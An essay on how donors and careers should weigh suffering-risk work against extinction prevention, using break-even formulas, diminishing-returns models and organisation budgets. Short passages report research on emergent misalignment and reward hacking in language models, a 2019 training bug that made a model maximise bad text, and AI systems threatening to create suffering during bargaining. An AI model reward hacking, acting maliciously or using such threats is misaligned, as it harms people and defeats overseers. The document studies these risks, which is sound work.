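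Another reason to split donations is the fear of backing the wrong cause and achieving nothing. Investors diversify for a similar reason, but they do it to protect themselves. *Giving What We Can's page on donating to one charity* points out that diversification should apply to the world's whole set of charities, so a donor can serve it best by giving everything to whichever charity is most underfunded. James Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, likewise rejects risk aversion in choices that affect other people's welfare. He finds the best reasons for splitting more persuasive for large grant-makers than for typical individual donors.

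### What changes when returns diminish

Large grant-makers can give enough money to change the marginal value of a cause. How fast it changes depends on how the benefits grow with funding. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015) proposed in *The law of logarithmic returns* that in fields with many different problems, the benefits grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources. Each doubling of the money then buys about the same additional benefit, whether from $1 million to $2 million or from $100 million to $200 million.

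Cotton-Barratt derives this by assuming that the problems in a field vary in difficulty over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems aren't systematically more valuable, and that no single discovery is far more valuable than the rest. Suppose ten problems cost about $1 million each to solve, ten cost $10 million and ten cost $100 million. Researchers who solve the easiest first spend $10 million on the first group, $100 million on the second and $1 billion on the third. Each group brings about the same benefit.

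As evidence, Cotton-Barratt notes that the number of new drugs approved in the United States has grown roughly in a straight line while the resources spent on developing them have grown exponentially, which is the pattern expected from logarithmic returns. Other causes may have contributed to this pattern. He calls the law a first approximation that can fail early in a field, when returns may be higher, and near its end, when they may be lower.

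Suppose returns are logarithmic, so the benefit from a cause is its weight w times the logarithm of its funding R. The next dollar is then worth w/R. A planner does best when the next dollar is worth the same in both causes, so she funds them in proportion to their weights. If Christiano's factor of 10 describes the two causes at equal funding, the weights are 1,000 for extinction and b for s-risks. With S = G, the shares are as follows.

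| N | b | Value of an s-risk dollar at equal funding (extinction dollar = 1) | S-risk share, constant returns | S-risk share, logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.002 | 0% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 11 | 0.011 | 0% | 1.1% |
| 100 | 101 | 0.101 | 0% | 9.2% |
| 999 | 1,000 | 1 | Any split | 50% |
| 999,999 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 100% | 99.9% |

For a planner with logarithmic returns, a little concern does justify a little money. For example, an N of 1 justifies $200,000 out of $100 million.

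In 2026 the research organisation Rethink Priorities launched a fund that divides donations among global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. Its staff estimate how cost-effective each recipient is now and how quickly that falls as more money arrives, then calculate a recommended split for an assumed budget of $200 million. Diminishing returns are one reason they favour dividing the money, and another is that they are unsure which moral views are right. The fund applies the same split to every donation. If it attracted only a small part of the $200 million, diminishing returns alone wouldn't justify that split, and the money would do more good in whichever cause had the highest marginal value.

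Logarithmic returns can't hold down to zero, because the first dollar would then be infinitely valuable and every cause with any weight should receive something. A more realistic assumption is that returns are nearly constant until a field has received some start-up sum, R₀, and diminish noticeably only after that. The benefit is then w times the logarithm of 1 + R/R₀. If the start-up sum is $1 million in both causes, a planner with an N of 1 gives nothing to s-risks until her budget passes $499 million. With an N of 100, the threshold is about $8.9 million. A small degree of concern can therefore be too small for a planner as well, depending on her budget.

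### For a small donor, existing funding decides

A small donor can't choose the shares, but she can compare them with what the two causes already receive. Suppose, for illustration, that extinction work receives $500 million a year. With logarithmic returns and an N of 1, s-risk work should receive 0.2% of that, or $1 million. Her entire gift should go to s-risk work if it receives less than this, and to extinction work if s-risk work receives more. The threshold is $5.5 million for an N of 10 and $50.5 million for an N of 100.

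Whether someone has reason to fund s-risk work therefore depends on her degree of concern relative to the field's existing funding. Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally may still have reason to fund it if the field is small enough. Someone with an N of 100 may have no reason to if donors who care even more have already funded it beyond her dividing line.

The result depends on what Christiano meant by "10 times less effective". If he was comparing the two causes at equal funding, the donor still has to account for neglectedness. If extinction work receives 100 times as much money, then with logarithmic returns its next dollar is worth 100 times less than it would be at equal funding. The break-even b falls from 1,000 to 10, and the donor needs an N of only 9. But if he meant the next dollar at 2017 funding levels, his 10 already includes neglectedness, and the break-even N stays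 at 999 because adjusting for it again would count it twice.

His words partly support both readings. He spoke of the "available" interventions, which sounds like the choices a donor actually had. But the best one he could think of was making civilisation less vulnerable to extortion, and he said this looked weaker than work on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) because it was less urgent. He didn't mention how crowded either field was. I lean towards the second reading, though not with much confidence. On that reading the number also goes out of date, since any growth in AI safety spending since 2017 would have lowered the value of the next dollar there. The factor of 100 is a probability and doesn't include neglectedness on either reading.

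These results also depend on how quickly returns diminish. Cotton-Barratt cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which found that the number of leading contributors to a scientific field grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root in young ones. If benefits in both causes grow with the square root of funding, a hundredfold difference in funding makes only a tenfold difference to the value of the next dollar. The break-even N on the first reading is then 99 instead of 9. A planner would also give s-risks a much smaller share, about 0.0004% with an N of 1 and 1% with an N of 100, because the shares would be proportional to the squares of the weights.

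### Careers

A planner can put 0.2% of a budget into s-risks, but a career can hardly be divided that finely. A person would have about half a day a year for s-risks, and she would spend it catching up on what she had missed. Someone choosing a field is therefore in much the same position as a small donor, and should compare what her whole working life would achieve in each field.

She should also consider where she would be most useful, which matters less when the resource is money. If she would achieve ten times as much as a typical researcher in s-risk work but only as much as a typical one in extinction work, the break-even b falls from 1,000 to 100 and the N she needs falls to 99. A gap that large is possible for someone with an unusual background, but a person who has always wanted to work on suffering may overestimate it.

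One person is a larger share of a small field than one donation usually is. Even so, if 20 people work on s-risks and returns are logarithmic, a 21st adds only about 2% less than the simple marginal calculation suggests. Moving a team of 20 into the field would double its size, and together the newcomers would achieve about 29% less than if each added as much as the 21st person does. An organisation that moves whole teams should plan for these diminishing returns, while an individual can mostly ignore them.

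### When the argument fails

Christiano's two guesses were round numbers in a forum comment. If each could be ten times too high or too low, the break-even b lies anywhere between 10 and 100,000, and with S = G the break-even N lies between 9 and about 100,000. Even with errors this large, s-risk work is worth less for someone with an N of 1 or 3 and worth more for someone with an N of a million. For anyone in between, the guesses are too imprecise to show which work is worth more, and better estimates of probability and tractability would help more than further thought about whether N should be 50 or 100.

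Some researchers who want more work on s-risks offer some support for a low probability. The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts in its beginner's guide that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction, and that this limits the value of reducing them on some moral views. The factor for effectiveness is less certain. Christiano compared s-risk work with AI alignment, so his 10 may be wrong for the donor who supports pandemic work. If she knows of an unusually good s-risk project, or her pandemic charity has run out of good uses for money, she should use those facts instead of his guess.

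The argument could also fail because the first dollars spent on s-risks might buy information. *EA Forum's entry on philanthropic diversification* lists learning about charities as a reason to support several, since active donors may more easily get information that improves their later gifts. Daniel thought that researchers had probably not yet found the best ways to reduce s-risks, and the text of his talk mentions possible easy gains, because existing work on existential risk isn't designed for s-risks. Christiano agreed that studying s-risks and looking for new interventions was much more attractive than any direct work then available. He thought this research was probably worth some money even for people with a more ordinary view of suffering and happiness.

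Information is valuable to a donor only if it could change what she does. Suppose a $1 million study has a 10% chance of finding an intervention 100 times as effective as the present ones. For someone with an N of 100, a dollar of s-risk work now does a tenth as much good as a dollar of extinction work, and after the discovery it would do about ten times as much. If she has $10 million to move, the discovery would be worth about $91 million of extinction work to her, and a 10% chance of it is worth about $9 million, far more than the study costs. For someone with an N of 1, even the improved intervention would do only a fifth as much good as extinction work. She wouldn't move any money after the discovery, so the study is worth nothing to her own allocation. It would be useful to her only if it might find an intervention more than 500 times as effective, or evidence that s-risks are far more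 likely than she had thought.

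## How likely are suffering risks, and what can money and people do about them?

The break-even points so far rest on Paul Christiano's guesses that s-risks are about 100 times less probable than extinction and that work on them is about 10 times less effective. Other people have guessed differently. Nobody has measured either quantity, because nothing of the kind has happened yet.

### Two guesses at the probability

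In its September 2022 profile of s-risks, 80,000 Hours guessed that outcomes worse than extinction are much less likely than extinction, but it gave no numerical estimate. It offered qualitative reasons for a low probability. There may be strong incentives to prevent such outcomes, and agents in general seem to seek happiness and avoid suffering. The profile adds that it is unclear whether life has continually improved over time, which weakens the second reason.

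*Why are we so complacent about AI hell?* estimates the likelihood of s-risks by starting from a "multipolar takeoff", in which several AI systems become very powerful at about the same time and none can dictate terms to the rest. It puts the chance of this at perhaps 90%, because progress from GPT-3 to GPT-4 had been fairly slow and slow progress lets rivals keep up. S-risks might then be 1–10% as likely as a multipolar takeoff. Multiplying the two gives 0.9% to 9%, and the final estimate is 0.1% to 10% for the period ending shortly after the first superintelligence.

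The 90% figure has some reasoning behind it, but the 1–10% figure has very little, even though it matters far more to the answer. The writer argues that one failure of coordination could start a war between AI systems, and that a single uncooperative system with 1% of the others' power might be enough to cause one. But a war between AI systems need not be an s-risk. Threatening to torture people gives no leverage over a system that cares only about making paperclips. Such threats can work only if at least one side cares about beings who can suffer.

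The width of the range makes a large difference to a donor. Suppose the chance of extinction is 10%. If the chance of an s-risk is 0.1%, extinction is 100 times as likely, which matches Christiano's guess. If the chance is 1%, extinction is 10 times as likely, and at 10% the two are equally likely. Suppose also that Christiano's factor of 10 for effectiveness is right, and that the s-risk outcome would contain as much suffering as a good future would contain happiness. The break-even N is then 999 if the chance of an s-risk is 0.1%, 99 if it is 1% and 9 if it is 10%. However, a war between AI systems might involve much less suffering than that, which would raise the break-even N.

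### Why people guess high or low

One reason to give a high estimate is that many separate routes could lead to a bad outcome. If there are ten independent routes with a 0.5% chance each, the chance that at least one leads to a bad outcome is about 4.9%. But most of the routes share conditions, such as a civilisation with vast resources and large numbers of minds that can suffer. If the 0.5% figures assume that those conditions hold, and there is only a one in five chance that they do, the total falls to about 1%.

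Another reason is that suffering has occurred on a large scale before. In its beginner's guide, the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that the rise of factory farming plausibly caused a large fraction of all the suffering in Earth's history. The number of land animals killed for meat grew from at least 10 billion a year in 1970 to about 70 billion in 2020. Slavery was similar in that slaveholders mostly wanted cheap labour and gave little moral consideration to the people they enslaved. Wild animals also suffer on a large scale without anyone causing it.

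These precedents are good evidence that people will tolerate enormous suffering when it makes something cheaper. They are weaker evidence about whether causing suffering will remain the cheaper option. Cultivated meat, for example, might one day cost less than meat from factory farms. If digital workers that don't suffer turn out to be easy to design, their owners will have little reason to use ones that do. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers it unknown how hard it would be to design workers that don't suffer.

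The main argument for assigning suffering risks a low probability is that hardly anyone wants the worst outcomes, so they would happen only if things went wrong in specific ways. Most of the goals an AI system could end up with involve neither causing nor preventing suffering, so a system that fails to share human values is unlikely to pursue suffering for its own sake. Very good futures are also a small part of what is possible, but many people are trying to bring them about.

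A "near miss" is an exception. Training a system to care about suffering makes suffering important in its decisions, so a small mistake could make the system increase suffering instead of reducing it. Something like this happened at OpenAI in 2019, when researchers wanted a language model to avoid text that people rated poorly and a bug made it produce as much of that text as it could. The stakes were low, and the episode doesn't show how often such a mistake would get past the checks on a far more powerful system. People who aren't sadists can also want others to suffer. Many believe that serious wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than deterrence or rehabilitation requires, and a ruler with advanced technology could act on that belief on a huge scale.

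The arguments that suffering risks are unlikely are strongest for suffering that somebody produces on purpose and as efficiently as possible. They are much weaker for suffering that occurs as a side effect, because that requires only indifference.

### How much suffering could there be?

The researcher Carl Shulman has asked whether the energy and computing power needed to produce a given amount of pain could instead produce an equal amount of pleasure.

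The answer affects S/G in the break-even formula. Suppose people in a good future devote 10% of their resources to happy minds, and a cruel agent in a bad future devotes 10% to suffering ones. If the same resources produce as much suffering as happiness, S equals G, as in the earlier calculations. If they produce ten times as much suffering, S is ten times G, and someone with an N of 1 considers the bad future 11 times as great a loss as extinction, instead of twice as great.

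For suffering as a side effect, the share of resources matters more. Suppose scientists devote 1% of a civilisation's computing power to simulations whose inhabitants can feel, and these inhabitants suffer at a tenth of the greatest possible intensity. With equal efficiency, S is a hundredth of G. Someone would need an N of 100 to think this suffering was as bad as the happiness in the good future was good.

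The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions an argument that digital minds could be more productive than biological ones and that people could design them to be happy. This is a reason to expect less biological suffering in the long run, but it doesn't compare designed pleasure with designed pain. With so little evidence either way, it is reasonable to start by assuming that the two are equally efficient, and a donor who relies on a large difference should be able to explain it.

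Even suffering that nobody optimises for can become astronomical if it spreads to enough planets. The Milky Way may contain billions of planets that could sustain life. If settlers spread wild animals to a billion of them, and evolution there resembled evolution on Earth, wild animals would suffer about a billion times as much in total as they do on Earth. This would easily count as an s-risk compared with past suffering, but it could still be small compared with the happiness or misery of digital minds that ran on the energy of whole stars.

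### Can anyone now alive make a difference?

S-risks might lie centuries ahead, and their probability may depend on things nobody can foresee. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. One response is to look for states of the world that would last a very long time once they began. For example, the first AI system able to outcompete its rivals might also be able to protect its goals from any later change. A donor who wanted to influence those goals would only have to predict events up to that point, though she would still need to know which goals lead to more suffering, which may be hard. The other response is to leave the main decisions to later generations, who will know more, and to help them now by promoting norms against risking immense suffering.

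The "AI hell" post argues that preventing s-risks is easier than aligning AI with human values, just as it is much easier at a shooting range to avoid killing the people beside you than to hit the centre of the target. But if an outcome is easy to avoid, other people may well avoid it without a donor's help. The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts a version of this point, saying that work on a problem deserves high priority only if the problem is hard enough, or obscure enough, that people with other aims might not solve it anyway.

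### Preventing destructive conflict between AI systems

Two AI systems might fight for the same reasons people do, even if both would have preferred to avoid it. Each may misjudge what the other is willing to risk, they may be unable to make believable promises, or they may disagree about what division is fair. If one threatens to create suffering to get its way and bargaining fails, the result could be far worse than a lost deal.

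A surrogate goal is meant to make such threats harmless. Suppose a blackmailer could threaten to create a billion suffering minds unless an AI system hands over some resources. Before any threat arrives, the system's designers give it an additional goal of stopping anyone from printing a certain meaningless number a trillion times. They give this goal exactly as much weight as preventing the suffering minds. The blackmailer can now threaten to print the number instead, and if the system refuses and the blackmailer carries out the threat, the printing wastes paper but creates no suffering.

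The system has to give in to the new threat as readily as it would have given in to the old one. If it gives in more readily, the change leaves its owners worse off. If it gives in less readily, the blackmailer has a reason to go back to threats of suffering. The blackmailer also has to believe that the new goal is real.

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a way of delegating decisions that leaves every party better off than it would otherwise have been. For instance, two governments might let AI systems negotiate over a disputed territory. They tell the systems to bargain exactly as they normally would, but to hold a lottery if they reach the point of war, with each side's chance of winning the lottery equal to its chance of winning the war. Both governments avoid the destruction, and the improvement is "safe" because neither has to predict how the bargaining would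 have gone. But this depends on the systems bargaining as they normally would, and a negotiator that knows failure leads only to a lottery might take a harder line, which could leave one side worse off.

The results so far are mostly theoretical. The Center on Long-term Risk's *Annual report and financial statements* (2024) lists two papers on safe Pareto improvements, one of them on "program games", in which each player chooses a computer program to act for it and the programs can read one another's code. The organisation says in its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) that it has begun drafting policies that would make AI systems more likely to use these methods, and that it plans to turn them into concrete requests to AI companies in 2026. None of this yet shows that a real AI system would be less likely to carry out a threat.

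It is also unclear how much this work adds, because sufficiently capable AI systems might discover and adopt a method that makes every party better off by themselves. But there may be several such methods, each favouring a different side, and the systems would have to agree on one before a crisis. The work makes a difference only where early help would lead AI systems to use a safe Pareto improvement that they would otherwise fail to use. The Center on Long-Term Risk has been studying when this is the case and has published some of its reasoning.

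### Personas and malicious traits in AI models

The best experimental evidence concerns the "personas" of language models, the characters they seem to take on in their answers. Researchers found that training a model further on examples of one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave maliciously in other situations too, an effect called emergent misalignment. The Center on Long-Term Risk collaborated on the original paper. It also contributed to a paper in which the effect arose from examples of "reward hacking", where a model exploits a flaw in how a task is scored, and to a case study in which the training examples contained no misaligned behaviour.

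It then led work on a countermeasure, inoculation prompting, in which researchers instruct the model during training to show the unwanted behaviour. The model learns to behave badly when asked, and this affects its general behaviour less. When researchers remove the instruction, the model is less likely to show the bad behaviour. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, Anthropic found the technique effective against reward hacking and the emergent misalignment that follows from it.

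These results are stronger evidence than a theory of bargaining because they come from experiments on real models, which other laboratories have followed up. But a model that gives malicious answers in a test would still need power, lasting goals and a wish for others to suffer before it could cause astronomical harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk is also studying spite more directly by testing whether models trained on zero-sum games become spiteful elsewhere. It has not published the results.

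The follow-up work at OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that the topic is useful. It also suggests that a donor may have less to contribute, because companies with far more money may do much of the remaining research themselves.

### Keeping cruel people away from advanced technology

The case for guarding against malevolent leaders starts from the finding that Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism, which psychologists call the Dark Tetrad, tend to occur together. The Center on Long-Term Risk infers from this that people who enjoy cruelty may be unusually good at manipulation and unusually eager for power. Even the worst dictators so far have died or lost power, but one with advanced AI might be able to prevent rebellion indefinitely and cause suffering on a scale that no earlier ruler could.

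The proposed safeguards include better protection of AI systems against theft and hacking, checks on the power of individuals inside AI companies, and more stable democracies. The correlations between traits support the diagnosis, but they don't show how much any safeguard would reduce the danger. Correlations measured in ordinary people may also be weak evidence about the very few who come to rule countries or run AI companies.

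People with no special interest in s-risks have good reasons to want the same safeguards. Forethought, a non-profit that studies the transition to superintelligent AI, sought $3.9 million in its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), partly for work on preventing coups carried out with AI. A donor who mainly wants to reduce s-risks should therefore ask which safeguards would otherwise go unfunded.

### Work that could make things worse

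Some well-meant work may increase suffering. Persuading people to care about more kinds of beings, for instance, should make them less willing to exploit digital minds or animals. But it could also lead people to create many more such beings because they value those beings' lives, and some of those lives might be miserable. If AI developers tried to train a system to share this wider concern and got it slightly wrong, the system could harm far more kinds of beings than one that had never considered them.

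Promoting suffering-focused ethics carries risks too. Opponents might respond by promoting the opposite values, so that both sides waste their effort, and some converts might take drastic action based on a poor understanding of the world. Work to align AI with human intentions may reduce some s-risks but increase others. The Center on Long-Term Risk has found that some efforts to promote safe Pareto improvements might undermine them.

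Suppose a project has a 60% chance of reducing expected suffering by one unit and a 40% chance of increasing it by one unit. Its expected benefit is 0.6 minus 0.4, or 0.2 units, a fifth of what it would be if success were certain. If Christiano's factor of 10 for effectiveness doesn't include the risk of increasing suffering, the factor should be 50, and the break-even b rises from 1,000 to 5,000. If the chances are 50% each, the expected benefit is zero, and no degree of concern about suffering can justify the cost. Extinction work can also backfire, and a fair comparison would reduce its value in the same way.

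The usual response is to do research before taking action. 80,000 Hours advises people to understand the area well before pursuing any substantive goal in it. The Center on Long-Term Risk is developing methods for judging whether its own projects on personas and bargaining would reduce s-risks, though much of that research is not public. This caution is sensible, but it makes the benefits of a donation harder to see, because the donation may at first lead only to a decision not to act.

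### Staff and money

The Center on Long-Term Risk and the smaller Center for Reducing Suffering appear most often as places to work on s-risks or to donate. The Charity Commission's *Center on Long-term Risk*, an entry in the official register for England and Wales, gives figures for the larger organisation in 2024, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's *2025 Budget* gives its plans for the following year. The Center for Reducing Suffering (2025) described its size in an appeal for donations. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* gives figures for two larger fields.

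| | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Center on Long-Term Risk | 17 employees (2024) | £2.36 million spent in 2024, £1.50 million budgeted for 2025 |
| Center for Reducing Suffering | 7, equal to about 5 full-time (late 2025) | About $125,000 a year in the past, at least $200,000 expected for 2026 |
| AI alignment and control | About 1,000 | About $185 million a year (rough estimate, explained below) |
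| Pandemic prevention | | About $1 billion a year from philanthropy |

The two amounts for the Center on Long-Term Risk are not fully comparable, because the budget excludes depreciation and the organisation's grantmaking fund. That fund made three grants totalling £128,874 in 2024. The organisation also lost staff in 2024 and 2025, so it may now have fewer than 17. The latest budget on its *Transparency* page, which it updated in October 2026, is still the one for 2025.

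In 2022, 80,000 Hours estimated that fewer than 50 people were working explicitly on s-risks. The two organisations' figures add up to 24 people, though the figures come from different years and some of those people are part-time. This total is compatible with the older estimate but can't replace it, because it leaves out independent researchers and people elsewhere. The "AI hell" post guesses that a tenth as many people work on s-risks from AI as on alignment. If 1,000 people now work on alignment and control, that ratio would mean about 100 work on s-risks, which is probably too high unless it includes people who reduce s-risks incidentally.

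The estimate for AI safety spending uses the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2024 cost per employee, about £139,000 including all overheads, for each of the 1,000 people. The estimate is probably too low, because AI companies pay more and spend heavily on computing power.

The two organisations' latest budgets total about $2.2 million at the exchange rate in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025). Philanthropists spend roughly 450 times as much on pandemic prevention. If returns are logarithmic and Christiano's factor of 10 compares the causes at equal funding, a donor to pandemic work would need an N of only about 1.2 to do more good by giving to s-risk work instead. The required N rises to about 11 if another $10 million of spending on AI conflict, personas and coups counts as s-risk work. But if Christiano's factor already accounts for existing funding, the required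 N is 999, however small the field is.

### What the next dollar or researcher would add

A small budget doesn't guarantee that more money would help. The Center on Long-term Risk had unrestricted reserves of about £2.5 million at the end of 2024, more than its budget for 2025. It sought another $400,000 for 2026 to hire up to five people, pay for computing power and keep a year's spending in reserve. In 2025 it received a record number of applications for its summer research fellowship but took only four fellows, partly to keep the quality of mentoring high. This suggests that the center has a greater shortage of experienced researchers than of money. If so, someone who could supervise others might help more than a donor who paid for another beginner.

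The Center for Reducing Suffering had reserves of only $75,000 in late 2025. It spent almost all its money on salaries in the first ten months of 2024, according to its *2024 Financial Report* (2024), and one of its founders does not need a regular salary. It said that $100,000 would let it keep key staff, while $200,000 would support the equivalent of three full-time people. A gift of $1,000 is therefore a much larger share of what it needs. But its main products are books, essays and introductory fellowships, whose effect on s-risks is even harder to trace than that of an experiment on a language model.

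## Does preventing extinction help or harm someone who worries about future suffering?

The donor's concern about suffering changes the value of her pandemic gift as well as that of s-risk work. If her $1,000 helps humanity survive, it makes everything that follows more likely, including suffering. The first break-even rule left this out by giving the good future a fixed value.

In their essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Althaus and Gloor compare preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets on the future. A tiny share of the tickets lead to utopias that almost anyone would welcome. Others lead to vast happiness along with some serious suffering, and the worst lead to suffering on an unprecedented scale. Someone who prevents a pandemic buys more tickets but doesn't change what is on them. By her own values, this is good only if the ratio of good to suffering she expects in the future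 (E) exceeds the ratio she requires (N).

E compares expected totals, which can differ greatly from what a typical future contains. Suppose the lottery has 100 equally likely tickets. One is a utopia with 10,000 units of happiness, 98 are middling futures with 10 units of happiness and 5 of suffering, and one is a disaster with 500 units of suffering. The tickets total 10,980 units of happiness and 990 of suffering, so E is about 11. Someone with an N of 5 would prefer an empty universe to 99 of these futures. She should still take a ticket if she goes by expected value, because the utopia is large enough to make up for the rest.

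### How high is E?

Some prominent effective altruists told Althaus and Gloor privately that they put E at 1,000,000. Althaus and Gloor think this is far too high, though they accept that E is greater than 1, and plausibly quite a bit greater, if extreme happiness and extreme suffering count equally. They argue that justifying a ratio of a million would require an enormous amount of evidence, because forecasters have to allow for dangers nobody has thought of and for mistakes in their own models. They also suspect wishful thinking, since people tend to overrate the chance of good events and dislike thinking about horrors.

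Even a small doubt about the model can greatly reduce E. Suppose someone's model predicts a million units of happiness and one of suffering, but she thinks there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong and the same total would be split evenly between the two. Expected suffering then rises from 1 unit to about 5,000, and E falls from a million to about 199.

This calculation assumes that the disappointing future is as large as the good one. If it is a thousand times smaller, E falls only to about 165,000. An optimist can say that it would probably be smaller, because a civilisation that set out to create happiness would create far more of it than an indifferent one would create of anything. One contributor to a 2022 report by Pilz, Bergman and colleagues argues similarly, expecting the extremes to decide the value of the future and finding it very hard to imagine an AI system that deliberately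 maximises suffering. Threats and near misses are the obvious ways this could be wrong.

In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, Gloor (2018) guessed that a future with nearly as much happiness as possible is about 40 times less likely than the many futures in which people or machines settle space with much less happiness. E could still be high, because one near-perfect future could contain more happiness than 40 mediocre ones. He agreed that people who weigh happiness and suffering about equally have reason to be optimistic. He roughly estimated that preventing bad futures becomes the priority for someone who thinks reducing extreme suffering is 100, or perhaps 1,000, times as important as creating the best possible happiness.

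E also depends partly on values. In *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, Althaus imagines an AI system that likes paperclips and dislikes spam emails. It could agree with a human about every future event and still have a very different E, because it counts different things as good. People's values differ less than this, but the differences still affect E. Someone who sees no value in a computer program that feels bliss will have a lower E than someone who does, even if both expect the same number of such programs.

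### A second break-even point

Suppose that a surviving humanity can expect one unit of suffering and E units of good. Survival is then worth E − N to someone with an exchange rate of N. If a sum of money raises the chance of survival by a proportion a, it is worth a(E − N) to her. If the same sum would instead cut expected suffering by a proportion c, and leave the good things as they are, it is worth cN. S-risk work does more good once cN exceeds a(E − N), which happens when

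N > E · a/(a + c)

(The present chance of survival also multiplies both gains, so it cancels out.) The break-even N for several values of E is as follows.

| E | S-risk work a tenth as effective (c = a/10) | Equally effective (c = a) | Ten times as effective (c = 10a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1 | 5 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 91 | 50 | 9.1 |
| 1,000 | 909 | 500 | 91 |
| 1,000,000 | 909,091 | 500,000 | 90,909 |

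The switch to s-risk work always comes before N reaches E. If E is 100 and both kinds of work are equally effective, someone with an N of 70 still thinks human survival is good, but she gets 70 units of value from s-risk work for every 30 from extinction work. She should move her money to s-risk work, but she has no reason to regret that other people fund pandemic prevention. She would think extinction work, taken by itself, does harm only if her N passed 100. A classical utilitarian with an N of 1 would switch only if he were quite pessimistic about the future or knew of very effective s-risk projects.

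Christiano's guesses also fit this formula. As before, suppose that the chance of extinction is 10%, the chance of an s-risk outcome is 0.1%, and that outcome contains as much suffering as a good future contains happiness. If all other futures are good, E is 899. Money that removes 1% of the extinction risk raises the chance of survival from 90% to 90.1%, so a is about 0.11%. By his factor of 10, the same money removes 0.1% of the s-risk, so c is 0.1%. The break-even N is then about 473, compared with 999 under the first rule. It is lower mainly because this formula includes the s-risk faced by the people saved from extinction.

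The formula leaves out the people who would die. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, a forum post, points out that extinction would cause 7.6 billion premature deaths (the world's population when it was posted), which matter even if creating happy people has no value. These deaths hardly change the result for a consequentialist who adds up trillions of future lives, but for someone who cares mostly about people already alive, they may be the main reason to prevent extinction, and a low E doesn't weaken that reason.

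### Would survival increase suffering?

*The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (Brauner and Grosse-Holz, 2018) defends preventing extinction after considering whether a future with humanity might be worse than one without it. Anthony DiGiovanni replied in 2021 that the expected value isn't robustly positive. He questioned the essay's moral premises and its predictions about future civilisations, and found s-risk work and other ways of improving the future more promising than reducing extinction risk. Pilz and colleagues criticised Brauner and Grosse-Holz's essay in 2022 for a contest in which teams look for weaknesses in influential claims.

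Brauner and Grosse-Holz first consider projecting the total welfare of everything now alive on Earth into the future. The present total is hard to estimate. Wild animals vastly outnumber people and farmed animals, so if their lives are even slightly bad on average, the total is very negative. Humans might still be improving it. Pilz and colleagues calculate that if human activity has reduced insect numbers by 10%, each person prevents about 14 million insect-years of life every year. That is an improvement only if insects can suffer and mostly do. It also provides little evidence about a future in which most minds may be digital.

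The critical team had agreed to argue against survival before doing most of its research. Even so, when the five members gave their own opinions, all of them put the chance that present efforts to prevent extinction do good at 50% or higher, though one was assuming classical utilitarianism. Aaron Bergman put the chance at only 30% for an imaginary button that lowers the risk of extinction and changes nothing else, but at 75% for the work people actually do, mainly because he expects AI alignment to reduce s-risks too. The members were new to the subject, so their numbers deserve little weight, but Bergman's two answers show why preventing extinction can do good or harm depending on the project.

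Many catastrophes would kill most people without ending civilisation for good. After talking to researchers who had studied recovery, Gloor guessed that a large biological or nuclear catastrophe is 80–93% likely to delay the settlement of space rather than prevent it. He inferred that preventing all such catastrophes would make settlement 10–20% more likely. But that can be right only if a catastrophe would otherwise have happened. If the chance of one is 10%, preventing it makes settlement only 0.7–2% more likely.

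The rebuilt civilisation might also be worse than ours. If 80% of collapsed civilisations recover, a collapse reduces expected suffering only if the rebuilt one would cause less than 1.25 times as much suffering as ours. If 93% recover, the limit is about 1.08 times. Gloor thinks a rebuilt civilisation would probably be worse, for instance because it might have worse values or worse relations between states, though he isn't confident. He still leans towards thinking that preventing these catastrophes slightly increases s-risks. Nobody can forecast the suffering in a rebuilt civilisation to within 25%, so even someone who cares only about suffering can't be sure whether pandemic prevention increases it.

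The same uncertainty affects projects meant to help people recover after a disaster. Althaus and Gloor mention that shelters may save humanity but leave it to rebuild with worse values. Gloor is somewhat more confident that a project would increase s-risks if it only made recovery more likely, but real projects usually do more than that. For example, new sources of food for use after a catastrophe might let survivors rebuild from a higher level of technology and order, which could be safer.

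### What would come after humanity?

If humans died out, animals would probably survive most disasters, and another intelligent species might evolve. Alien civilisations might also settle the regions that humans would have reached. Human survival then matters less, because others could produce similar happiness and suffering. A 50% chance that a successor would produce the same mixture would halve the value of preventing extinction for someone who welcomes the future, and halve the harm for someone who doesn't. With an E of 100 and equally effective work, the break-even N falls from 50 to about 33.

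A successor could also be better or worse than humanity. Pilz and colleagues mention that humans have extended moral concern from their own tribes to other people and, partly, to animals. They weigh this against genocide, factory farming, and an unusual tendency among primates to plan attacks. We have no alien civilisation to compare ourselves with, so this evidence doesn't show whether humans would be above or below average.

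If suffering is common on distant planets, only a surviving civilisation could relieve it, so extinction would be a loss even for someone who cares only about reducing suffering. Gloor thinks this is a minor consideration because the visible universe looks empty and the rescuers would need both great power and lasting compassion. He thinks settlers are more likely to cause new suffering than to find much to relieve.

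### Can later generations decide?

Another argument for survival is that extinction can't be reversed. If humanity survives, wiser descendants can work out whether settling space is a good idea, and stop if it isn't. Some people think this makes preventing extinction the top priority even for someone who sees only a 1–20% chance that the moral views that value a large, happy future are right.

Gloor objects that the option would be used mainly in futures where it matters least. Careful, compassionate people who are willing to change course would probably avoid most of the suffering anyway, and the worst futures are those in which such people have lost control. If the futures where they are in charge contain only 1% of all expected suffering, their freedom to decide can prevent at most that 1%.

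*Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, an excerpt from a master's thesis, reaches the same conclusion and notes that Brauner and Grosse-Holz had argued the point before. So even writers who defend survival on other grounds don't rely much on option value. Gloor himself gives it some weight, because later generations might discover a consideration that reverses current views on which futures are worst.

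### Why AI alignment is a special case

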